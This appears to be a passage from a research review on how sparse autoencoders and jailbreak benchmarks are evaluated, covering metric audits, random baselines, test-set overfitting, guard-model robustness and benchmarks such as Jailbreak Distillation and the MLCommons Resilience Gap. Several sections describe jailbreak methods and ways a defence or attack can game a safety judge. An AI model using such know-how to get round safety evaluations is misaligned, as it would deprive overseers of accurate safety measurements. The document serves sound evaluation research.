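$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{16384} c_i\, d_i + b.$$

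Each *d* is the direction of one true feature, each *c* is that feature's strength, and *b* is a constant offset. About 34 features are active at a time, and the rest have a strength of zero. Because there are many more features than dimensions, the directions overlap slightly. Most of the features form trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and two features with the same parent are never active together. In a language model, for example, "golden retriever" might be a child of "dog", which might be a child of "animal". Some features are far more common than others.

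The SAE sees only the activations. It has 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of features, because researchers assume the same is true of real language models. Two measures then give its true quality:

- Alignment pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
- The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

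Matryoshka SAEs did best among the SAEs, with an F1 of about 0.88, while ordinary probes trained on labelled examples averaged 0.974. SAEs trailed supervised probes even on data built to suit SAEs, as they had on real models in Kantamneni and colleagues' probing study. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction but did poorly on both ground-truth measures, which is direct evidence that ranking SAEs by reconstruction can be wrong.

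Chanin used the same data to test the metrics. He trained 35 SAEs of five designs and wrote artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. For example, one probing task is to detect whether feature 1,347 is active. In the SCR tasks, two features from different trees replace profession and gender. The table shows how well each metric's ranking of the 35 SAEs agreed with their ranking by true quality, for features the SAEs were wide enough to represent.

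| Metric and setting | Rank correlation with alignment | Rank correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, 1 latent | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features, 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined features, 16 latents | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP, 10 latents off | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents off | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents off | +0.65 | +0.41 |
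| SCR, 100 latents off | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, 500 latents off | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing tracked alignment fairly well, but its scores were too close to the maximum to measure further improvement. With 16 latents and single features, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, while their true alignment ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

At its standard setting, TPP did not correlate with alignment. The correlation was higher (+0.42) on tasks about features that the SAEs were too narrow to represent. Chanin had included those tasks as a control, expecting no correlation.

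SCR's results are more mixed than his advice to abandon it suggests. With 10 latents switched off, SCR correlated with alignment about as strongly as sparse probing did. But he also built a perfect SAE out of the first 4,096 true features, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it did. A researcher who kept improving an SAE's SCR score would therefore at some point be making it less like the perfect SAE. One possible reason is that a perfect SAE stores each feature in a single latent, so switching off ten latents also removes nine that should have stayed on. With 50 or more latents switched off, better SAEs tended to score lower.

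Chanin repeated the test on three altered versions of the artificial data. At the standard setting, SCR's correlation with alignment ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, a swing he considers too large to come from noise in the choice of tasks. But each version had only five trained SAEs, and the rank correlation of five unrelated pairs has a standard deviation of 0.5, so chance differences between the SAEs could explain much of the swing. TPP's correlations were higher on the altered versions (+0.65 to +0.77) than on the original data (+0.18). These TPP figures include the perfect SAE and some deliberately broken ones, which are easy to rank. Even so, the finding that TPP does not track true quality rests mostly on one artificial dataset.

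He could not test automated interpretation in this way, because it needs real text, or RAVEL, because it needs a language model with factual knowledge. His artificial version of sparse probing supports sae-probes only indirectly, because it does not use that metric's datasets. More broadly, nobody knows how closely the artificial data resemble a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that every feature is a single fixed direction, and they had to guess the number of features and the strength of the correlations. They recommend using SynthSAEBench to develop designs quickly and then testing the promising ones on real models.

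Studies can also rank designs differently on a benchmark with known answers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a run on SynthSAEBench in which Matryoshka had the worst feature recovery of four designs, with an average similarity of 0.31 at 20 active latents, compared with 0.44 for JumpReLU and 0.64 for TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka better than JumpReLU. The two teams used different training settings and slightly different measures of recovery, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had adjusted the Matryoshka training to reduce dead latents. Researchers who want to compare results on SynthSAEBench will also have to use the same training settings and measure of recovery.

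*Sanity Checks* also used simpler artificial data, with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, and nearly all of those were common ones.

### Shuffled and random SAEs

Another way to test a metric is to score an SAE that should fail. Chanin made two broken copies of a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B. In one, he shuffled the decoder, so each latent activated as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. In the other, he replaced the weights with random ones and adjusted the threshold to keep the usual number of latents active. He scored all three SAEs on a reduced set of tasks, so their scores are comparable only with each other.

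| Metric | Intact SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents off | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents off | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder made no difference to either version of sparse probing or to automated interpretation, because all three depend only on which latents are active. The most reliable metric in the audit therefore cannot detect a useless decoder, even though steering a model with an SAE depends on the decoder. SCR did detect the damage. TPP also fell, but its score for the intact SAE was so noisy (a standard deviation of 0.029) that the drop is less convincing.

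If researchers followed Chanin's advice to drop SCR and TPP, RAVEL would be the only one of the six metrics that tests the decoder, and SAEBench's version of RAVEL comes with data for Gemma-2-2B only. Those who work on other models would have to rely on reconstruction scores, which are a poor guide to the quality of the latents.

The random SAE scored about 0.74 on both probing metrics, far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so a reader who saw only that score might mistake the random SAE for a weak but real one. It scored 0.694 on automated interpretation, about what a judge would get by always answering "inactive".

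*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests SAEs that are only partly random. The team trained three kinds of baseline on the same data as ordinary SAEs. One has a decoder frozen at random values, and another has a frozen random encoder. In the third, a "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the results for the BatchTopK design on Gemma-2-2B, with 160 latents active:

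| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Sparse probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The abstract says that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs", and gives their scores as 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL. No single baseline achieved all three scores. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which did much worse on RAVEL, and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse on sparse probing.

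"Match" is also too strong given the team's own significance tests. Across two designs and three model layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With three runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons are only weak evidence that the SAEs were equal. On a later layer of Gemma and on a Llama model, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on RAVEL. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, since it would preserve all the other facts but fail to change the intended one. In those two settings the edits probably failed for the trained SAEs as well, so the small gaps there provide little information about the baselines.

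The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. The team calculates that an arbitrary true feature has almost no chance (less than 1 in 10³¹⁵) of lying within the permitted range of any latent. But a latent can be useful without pointing almost exactly at a feature. If *r* is its random starting direction and *u* is any direction perpendicular to *r*, training can move it to

$$w=0.8\,r+0.6\,u,$$

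which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with *u*. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this baseline has a lot of room to learn. The team did try a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to about 0.31. The RAVEL score then fell only to 0.681, so the objection explains part of the result at most.

Chanin's shuffled SAE helps explain the frozen decoder's success. Sparse probing and automated interpretation ignore the decoder, so we could expect a baseline with a trained encoder to do well on them. The frozen encoder is a better test of those two metrics. It scored 0.638 on sparse probing with one latent, clearly below the trained SAE, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretation.

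Chanin cites the random-baseline study as complementary to his own audit, and his results partly address its findings. His fully random SAE did worse than the intact one on all six metrics, which suggests that much of the baselines' success came from the parts the study's team had trained. The team describes its findings as a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict against SAEs.

The gaps are still uncomfortably small for ranking designs by these scores. On sparse probing with one latent, fully trained SAEs scored 0.029 higher than SAEs trained with a random decoder. That is less than the 0.035 difference needed, according to Chanin's audit, to tell two SAEs apart when each is scored only once.

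## Tests of whether new work overfits the suites

Once a suite becomes popular, researchers have a reason to tune their methods to it. A method overfits a suite when its gains on the suite's score do not carry over to new test material or to the quality the score is meant to measure. Such gains can arise in different ways, and each way needs its own test.

| What the work fits too closely | What happens to the gains | Evidence that would show it |
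|---|---|---|
| The test items | They shrink on new requests or datasets of the same kind | Scores for earlier and later methods on new items that somebody collected in the same way |
| The scoring rule | They survive on new items but shrink when people or an unrelated judge score the responses | Independent scores for the same responses, again for earlier and later methods |
| The question asked | They survive both checks, but safety or understanding does not improve, because effort went where the score was | A measure of the quality from outside the suite, and a reason to think the effort would have achieved more elsewhere |

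A defence can overfit to the attacks in a suite as well as to the behaviours. HarmBench introduced R2D2, a defence trained against GCG, which did very well against GCG and similar attacks but much worse against others.

Overfitting to the question is the hardest kind to establish, because nobody can observe what researchers would have done without the suite. Suites are also partly meant to concentrate effort. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), benchmarks began as a tool for funding decisions and became the main way machine-learning researchers coordinate their work and justify new algorithms. This concentration is harmful only if the shared problem is a poor substitute for the real one.

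### The best of twenty equal methods

The method at the top of a leaderboard usually looks better than it is, even if nobody has tuned anything. Suppose 20 teams each test one attack on 100 behaviours, and every attack has a true success rate of 50%. The standard error of each measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{100}}=0.05,$$

or five percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 20 scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate. The best attack therefore looks about nine points better than it is. It would lead the table with about 59% and fall back to about 50% on 100 new behaviours.

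The winner's advantage depends more on the number of behaviours tested than on the number of attacks compared. Comparing 100 equally effective attacks instead of 20 raises it from about nine points to between 12 and 13, while testing on 400 behaviours instead of 100 halves it. The same arithmetic applies when a single team tries 20 settings of its own attack and publishes the best one.

The effect is smaller in real suites because all the attacks are tested on the same behaviours, so an easy list raises every score together. If half of the error variance is shared, the winner's advantage falls to between six and seven points. The effect is also smaller when one method is far ahead, since that method would win without luck. But a new attack that beats the previous best by five points on 100 behaviours may be no better.

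SAE research has the same problem, except that the chance variation comes from the evaluation's random seed instead of from which items are on the list. In Chanin's audit, SAEBench's one-latent sparse probing score had a standard deviation of 0.009 across reseeds, so the best of 20 equally good SAEs, each scored once, would look about 0.017 better than it is. Noise between training runs would add to this, and Chanin found that on some metrics the best-scoring variant changed with the training seed.

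### What reusing a test set can do

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, worked out how far scores can drift from the truth when many people reuse one test set. Their setting is a machine-learning competition in which *k* submissions share *n* test items. If the participants choose all *k* methods before seeing any scores, then

$$\Pr(\text{some score is wrong by more than }\varepsilon)\le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

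With 100 items and 20 methods, this guarantees with 95% confidence that every score is within about 18 points of its true value. With 1,000 methods, the margin widens only to about 23 points. These are worst-case margins, so they are looser than the nine-point average in the example above. The margin grows roughly as √(log *k* / *n*), so a test set can support very many methods as long as nobody learns from the scores.

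A test set can support far fewer submissions when participants use earlier scores to design later ones. Blum and Hardt imagine a participant who must guess a hidden list of yes-or-no labels and knows nothing about them. The participant submits random lists, keeps those that get more than half the labels right, and combines them by majority vote. The combined list beats chance on the leaderboard by an amount that grows as √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of labels used for scoring. Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies this error by ten, compared with about 1.7 for methods chosen in advance. In a simulation with 12,000 labels, the leaderboard used 4,000, and the combined list did no better than guessing on the other 8,000.

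Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score, so participants learn almost nothing from small fluctuations. The error again depends only on the logarithm of *k*, whatever strategy they follow.

Real competitors seem to overfit much less than the imagined one. Blum and Hardt reanalysed a contest to predict the quality of photographs on Kaggle, a competition website, with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. The leading submissions did slightly worse on the public part of the test than on the hidden part, which is the reverse of overfitting. One possible reason is that people who only check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their last one are already following the Ladder's rule. However, the top ten submissions were largely tied. On the hidden data, Blum and Hardt found a statistically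 significant difference between the first submission and only two of the other nine, after correction for multiple tests.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) extended this check to more than 100 Kaggle competitions. In each, participants repeatedly scored their work against one test set, and the organisers then used a separate set once for the final ranking. Comparing the two rankings gave little evidence of substantial overfitting.

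Jailbreak suites lack some of the protection that these competitions had. Kaggle hides the labels and returns one number per submission. HarmBench and JailbreakBench publish their behaviours, so a researcher can see which ones an attack failed on and adjust the attack, and a developer can train a model to refuse all of them. No one counts how often each team runs the suite before publishing.

Even a Ladder leaderboard would need more test data in a field with many groups. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items a Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Research groups that read each other's papers and build on whatever scored best are somewhat like one participant with many accounts.

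### The ImageNet retest

The best-known test of item overfitting comes from image recognition. By 2019, researchers had been competing on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of both sets. They took images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and for ImageNet used only photographs from a similar period. They ran old and new classifiers on the 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 new ImageNet images.

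Every classifier's accuracy fell, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. Taken alone, this drop could suggest that a decade of work had overfitted to the test sets.

To check this, Recht and colleagues split the change in a classifier's error into three parts. Let *S* be the old test set and *S′* the new one, and let *D* and *D′* be the populations of images they came from. If *L* is the error rate on each, then

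$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'}).$$

The first bracketed term is the adaptivity gap, which is how much tuning to the old test set inflates a classifier's measured accuracy. The second is the distribution gap, which arises if the new images are harder or easier as a group than the old ones. The third is sampling error, which was about one point for a test of 10,000 images, far too small to explain the drop.

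A single classifier's scores cannot separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, but scores for a long series of classifiers can. Later ones are the product of more tuning on the old test set, so if tuning explained the drop, they should lose more than earlier ones. They generally lost less. On ImageNet, the relation between old and new accuracy was approximately

$$\text{new}=1.11\times\text{old}-20.2,$$

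in percentage points, and the slope on CIFAR-10 was 1.69. Each point gained on the old test was therefore worth more than a point on the new one. The team could also restore the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of the new images, which suggests that small differences in how people select images caused most of the drop.

The order of the classifiers hardly changed. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, ranked 64th on both versions of ImageNet, although its accuracy fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Among the close competitors at the top, the first-placed classifier dropped to third and the fourth rose to first.

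### Whether the argument carries over to jailbreaks

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the Ladder paper and the study of Kaggle competitions, uses results like these to defend benchmarks in general. In *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts most of the usual complaints about fixed test sets, including that researchers overfit them. He replies that model rankings transfer between datasets to a surprising degree, although accuracy figures do not. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a deliberately different collection of noisy web images, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. He concludes that rankings are "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

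If this held for jailbreak suites, the doubts about individual success rates would matter much less. A reader could disregard the 80% and the 60% and still trust that one attack was better than the other.

Small test sets are one obstacle to checking whether rankings hold on new behaviours. Suppose two attacks have true success rates near 50% that differ by five points, and a team tests both on 100 new behaviours. With independent errors, the worse attack would come out ahead about one time in four. On 10,000 items, this would almost never happen. The ImageNet rankings also covered a much wider range of quality, with original accuracies from 21% to 83%, so most pairs of classifiers were unlikely to change places. Attacks reported to improve on earlier ones by a few points are more like the handful of classifiers at the top, which did change places.

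Hardt doubts that the old stability extends to language models. Developers train them on huge amounts of web text, and outsiders can't tell how much of a test each model has already seen. He compares this to a weaker student beating a better one by cramming for the exam. He proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task data before the test, so that all of them get the same preparation. This makes sense for measuring ability but less so for safety. Training every model to refuse the same examples before testing would show which one learns to refuse most readily, but a user wants to know how safe the released model is.

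Existing comparisons do not establish whether jailbreak rankings hold when the test set changes. GCG beat PAIR against Vicuna on both HarmBench and JailbreakBench, but the rankings of seven attacks in Security Cube and CASCADE agreed only loosely. In both comparisons, the judge, the number of tries or the response length changed along with the behaviours. An equivalent of the ImageNet retest would keep all of these fixed and replace only the behaviours, using the same procedure to write the new ones. Luo and Han came closer to this for defences. They tested their best combination of defences on mostly new behaviours and newer models, and it kept almost all of its effect.

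The more basic difference is that an attacker can study a defence and change the input to suit it, whereas a photograph stays the same whatever the classifier. A ranking of defences by how well they stop a fixed set of prompts may well be repeatable, but it need not match their order against attackers who adapt.

### New and reworded harmful requests

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested safety systems on requests that differ from the familiar public ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guard models, the separate models that screen requests for harm, on 1,300 prompts from published collections, including JailbreakBench, and on 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy was 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts.

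Chance cannot explain a gap of that size, because the margin of error on 145 prompts is at most about eight points. But the gap is easy to miss in the overall figure. If that figure pools all the prompts, about 90% of which are public, a 57-point drop on the rest lowers it by less than six points.

The study interprets the gap as a sign of severe overfitting to public prompts, perhaps because developers had trained on them. This is plausible, but the new prompts also put the request in a professional context, which makes the harm harder to recognise than in the openly harmful public prompts. In Recht and colleagues' terms, the 57.2-point gap combines an adaptivity gap with a distribution gap, and the comparison does not separate them. A third group of prompts that are new but as openly harmful as the public ones could separate them. If guard models did well on those, the difficulty of the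 professional-context prompts would explain most of the drop.

*GuardNet* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model processes), reports a more extreme example. An existing detector, protectai-v2, had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data. On 200 JailbreakBench requests, half of them harmful, its F1 score was 0.000, meaning it flagged none of the harmful ones. *GuardNet* presents this as evidence of memorisation.

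A score of exactly zero suggests something else may be wrong as well. JailbreakBench's behaviours are plain harmful requests with no signs of an attack, so a detector that looks for those signs could miss all of them even if it had memorised nothing. The team was also promoting a rival detector. The result is good evidence that a perfect score on one public test need not carry over to another, but weaker evidence about why.

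The wording of test requests may be part of the explanation. *Intent Laundering* (2026) finds that an unusual number of the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench announce bad intent or ask for things like "step-by-step instructions". It argues that even unskilled criminals rarely write this way. HarmBench's builders based its behaviours on companies' lists of forbidden uses, which may have encouraged such wording. A model could score well on these datasets by reacting to the phrases, and neither a larger sample of similar requests nor a better judge would reveal the problem.

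*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a study of why safety training makes models refuse harmless requests, provides some evidence that models react to the phrases, which word counts cannot show. The researchers extracted the harmless parts of harmful requests in the training data, such as everyday events or ways of asking for help. After safety training, models refused many of these fragments. Refusals clearly fell when the researchers reworded the fragments to be less like the original requests.

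This result concerns harmless requests and the models' own training data, so it does not measure overfitting to a suite, but it suggests one way overfitting could happen. A developer who trains on public behaviours, or close copies of them, may teach a model to recognise their wording more than their purpose. Such a model would probably also refuse innocent requests with similar wording, and JailbreakBench's benign counterparts could reveal some of those refusals.

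### Tests that respond to the defence

Some defences that did well on fixed sets of prompts have failed when evaluators adapted their tests to the defence. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a workshop version of their position paper, explains why it is hard to write a standard adaptive test that a suite could use to catch such failures.

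With image classifiers, a program could do most of the adapting of an attack to each defence. The tester limited how much the image could change, and the program used the classifier's gradients to search within that limit for the most damaging change. The same procedure worked against many defences and consistently found worse failures than people could. With language models, there is no formula for harm that a program could maximise, and text does not vary smoothly as pixel values do. Rando and colleagues report that people still find worse failures in language models than automated methods do.

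The result of an adaptive test of a language model depends on who carries it out. If one team breaks a defence and another does not, the second team may have had less time or skill. This makes defences tested by different teams hard to compare, which is the problem the suites were supposed to solve. Commercial systems make comparison even harder because they have hidden safeguards and change without notice.

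In their position paper, Rando and colleagues consider one way round this: researchers could define an artificial task with strict limits, for example by allowing an attacker to change only a fixed part of the prompt. They favour such well-defined problems for scientific work because results could be compared properly. The task would be easier to standardise, but success at it would be at most a necessary condition for safety, because real attackers would ignore the limits. Researchers have mostly preferred to study unrestricted attacks.

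Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but argue that worst-case security has barely improved. Developers who work to lower a suite's attack success rate can make real progress on that average while leaving a determined attacker with almost as good a chance as before. That would be overfitting to what the suite measures, and no set of new behaviours would reveal it.

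A defence can also fit the scoring rule. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a defence uses the suite's judge as a filter and blocks every response the judge classifies as harmful. Its measured attack success rate is then zero by definition, however many harmful responses the judge misclassifies. JailbreakBench's ban on using its judge rules out this case, but not a filter built on a similar model.

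Attacks can gain in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the model they used as a judge also wrote prompts or guided the search for some of the attacks they tested, so their evaluation was not fully independent. Human checks of many-try attacks have shown that much of a score can come from the judge's mistakes. To find out whether this is getting worse, somebody would have to label responses from earlier and later attacks under the same conditions and see whether false successes make up a growing share.

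### When better reconstruction means worse latents

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with the wrong latents can look better than one with the right latents on the usual plot of reconstruction against sparsity. This happens when L0, the average number of active latents, is lower than the number of concepts present.

A small invented example shows how. A model represents two concepts by perpendicular directions *u* and *v*, each of length 1. Half of the inputs contain both concepts and the other half contain only one, but the SAE may use only one latent per input. A correct SAE, with one latent for *u* and one for *v*, reconstructs the single-concept inputs perfectly. On the others it misses a whole concept, for a squared error of 1, so its average error is 0.50. Now replace its latents with the mixtures

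$$w_1=0.8u+0.6v,\qquad w_2=0.6u+0.8v.$$

The error is now 0.36 on inputs with one concept and 0.04 on inputs with both, for an average of 0.20. The second SAE reconstructs the activations much better, although neither of its latents represents a single concept.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same thing in artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. They then trained an SAE with an L0 of 5 and compared it with one they had built from the true features and restricted to the same L0. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of the SAE built from the true features. On the usual plot of reconstruction error against L0, a training method that found the true features would therefore look worse than one that did not.

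In a smaller test with two features active on average, they started an SAE at the correct answer with its L0 set to 1.8, and training moved it away, so the problem isn't that training gets stuck in a bad solution. They also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, which means some small change to it always improves reconstruction.

The mixing follows correlations in the data, so a latent picks up some of another feature if the two often occur together, and a negative amount of it if they rarely do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a French poetry latent that contains a bit of "not Harry Potter". They suspect this mixing contributes to the disappointing results of steering with SAEs, since turning up such a latent would also push the model in directions that correspond to no concept.

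Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model. They propose to estimate it from how much the latents' directions overlap, using the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the *h* latents:

$$c_{\mathrm{dec}}=\frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lvert\cos(d_i,d_j)\rvert,$$

where *d* is a latent's direction in the decoder. In the artificial data this was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and a small Llama model, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing scores peaked near the same point. They conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0, because a quick search of public collections showed that values under 100 are very common.

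The artificial experiments are convincing about the plot, but the evidence doesn't fully support the claim about most existing SAEs. That claim rests on two small models, and the best L0 may well depend on the model and the width of the SAE. The curves were also sometimes so flat that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the measure to rule out bad values rather than to find an exact one. The independent support comes from sparse probing, which is itself a proxy metric.

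If they are right about Gemma-2-2B, most of the L0 range that SAEBench's documentation recommends, 20 to 200, would be too low. Matryoshka SAEs' lead, which often disappeared above an L0 of 200, could then come partly from coping better with too few active latents, though their good results on artificial data suggest that it has other causes too.

*Sparse but Wrong* shows that the older reconstruction score can reward the wrong thing, and Chanin's audit of SAEBench's other measures found that some are noisy or track the wrong quality. The audit shows that a researcher could improve a score without improving an SAE, but neither study tests whether published designs have overfitted SAEBench. The closest case is the Matryoshka team's choice of fixed dictionary sizes, which was ordinary tuning with a small effect.

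Direct evidence would require something like the ImageNet retest. A team could take designs from before and after SAEBench's release, train each with several seeds, and score them on the suite's tasks and on new tasks of the same kind. If the later designs had larger gains on the old tasks than on the new ones, that would mean researchers had been fitting their designs to the suite's particular items. The 113 datasets of sae-probes could serve as the new tasks for designs tuned only on the original 35. But testing for overfitting to the scoring rule would also require SAEs whose true quality is known, which so far only artificial data can provide.

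## Suites that renew or hide their test material

Maintainers can make it harder for people to fit their work to a suite's test material by regenerating the material, keeping it secret or retiring the suite. Each of these also makes results harder to compare over time or harder for outsiders to check.

### Rebuilding a test from existing attacks

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, propose a fixed set of attack prompts that a team can replace by running the same software again. A static list gives every model the same prompts, but developers can eventually train on it. An automated attack writes new prompts for each target, so two models face different tests, often with unequal amounts of computation. The proposal tries to avoid both problems, in four steps:

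1. The team starts with a list of harmful requests, in this case HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours.
2. It runs several existing attacks on every request against a few development models, which produces a large pool of candidate prompts.
3. It counts how many of the development models each candidate jailbreaks.
4. It keeps 500 candidates, chosen mainly by that count, and gives the same 500 to every model under test.

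The four development models were small and open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues used four attacks for a single-prompt version of the test and another four for a version with longer conversations. The team runs the compute-intensive search for prompts only once, when it builds the test.

Selection made a large difference. In the single-prompt version, 500 candidates chosen at random had an average ASR of 53.1% on models that had played no part in the construction. The 500 with the highest counts reached 81.8%, while HarmBench's plain requests reached 18.4%. The team then tried the selected prompts on 13 such models, including newer, larger and unrelated ones, and ten had a higher ASR than the development models' average. (The paper puts every one of the 13 above 60%, yet another of its tables gives 7.0% for a model called Llama3-8B-RR.)

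A test with a high ASR can still be poor at distinguishing models. Zhang and colleagues also measured how many pairs of models each test separated, counting a pair as separated when the two models' 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Of the 45 possible pairs among ten models, the random selection separated 39 and the most successful prompts only 32, because prompts that break nearly every model do little to distinguish them. Choosing purely by success also dropped 45 of the 200 requests. Another rule, which takes the best prompts for each request in turn, kept all 200 requests and separated 38 pairs, with an ASR of 73.3%.

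Choosing prompts by a judge's verdicts may also favour prompts whose harmless responses the judge tends to mistake for harmful ones. Using several development models doesn't remove this risk, because the same judge scores all of them.

To find out whether a rebuilt test would rank models in the same order, the team changed the construction in five ways and compared the rankings of ten models. If *d* of the 45 pairs change order, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) is

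$$\tau = 1-\frac{2d}{45}.$$

| Change to the construction | Pairs that changed order | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts instead of 500 | 1 | 0.956 |
| No OLMo model among the development models | 2 | 0.911 |
| No Gemma model | 2 | 0.911 |
| No Llama models | 3 | 0.867 |
| None of the original prompts | 4 | 0.822 |

The last row is the most relevant to renewal because it used entirely new prompts, and 41 of the 45 model pairs kept their order. This is good evidence that the prompts can be replaced, though the conditions were favourable. The rebuilt version used the same requests, attacks and judge, and the models' scores ranged from 7% to over 97%, so most pairs were easy to rank.

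Nobody had yet tuned a model to the first version, either. A model whose developer had trained on the old prompts should fall in the ranking when new ones replace them. Zhang and colleagues found that the two versions agreed before any such tuning, so a later disagreement would be some evidence that tuning was the cause. Jailbreak research lacks an equivalent of the ImageNet retest, and this comparison would come close to one.

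Renewing a suite with new attacks is a bigger change, and rankings could then shift for good reasons. A harness such as Jailbreak Foundry, which has 30 working attacks, could supply them. Zhang and colleagues do not offer their method as a replacement for testers who attack each model directly.

### The MLCommons benchmark and the Resilience Gap

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that builds AI benchmarks, keeps its attacks secret. Its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from October 2026, sends each harmful request to a model twice, first in plain form and then as altered by an attack. The headline score is the Resilience Gap,

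$$\mathrm{RG}=\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{baseline}}-\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{attack}},$$

where NVR is the share of responses that the judge considers safe. A model with 90% safe responses to plain requests and 70% under attack has a gap of 20 percentage points. Unlike an ASR, the gap leaves out harm that the model would have done without any attack. But a small gap does not mean that a model is safe, since one that gives unsafe responses to half of all requests in both conditions has a gap of zero.

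The requests come from about 12,000 public practice prompts for AILuminate, the consortium's general safety benchmark. MLCommons ran these prompts on 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. It ranked the kept requests by how many models had responded safely, because an attack has no refusal to overcome when a model already responds unsafely. Two reviewers then picked 24 clear, easily transformed requests from the top 75 in each of 11 hazard categories, for a total of 264.

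MLCommons applied twelve attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, but left one out of the results because the judge could not handle it properly. To prevent hand-picking, MLCommons chose the eight open-weight models by download counts from one hosting company's catalogue, with at most one per developer in each size class. Three have up to 31 billion parameters, and the five larger ones include DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-OSS 120B.

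The judge, a pipeline of language models, gives each response two ratings from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it helps somebody carry it out. In nine of the categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe. A response that condemns a crime but explains how to commit it therefore counts as unsafe, as does one that endorses the crime without giving useful help. StrongREJECT would give the second response a low score.

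Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an average gap of 7.57 points. These are the results by hazard, from the lowest plain-request rate to the highest, in per cent, with gaps in percentage points:

| Hazard | Unsafe, plain request | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56 | 16.67 | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65 | 17.85 | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21 | 14.78 | 9.57 |
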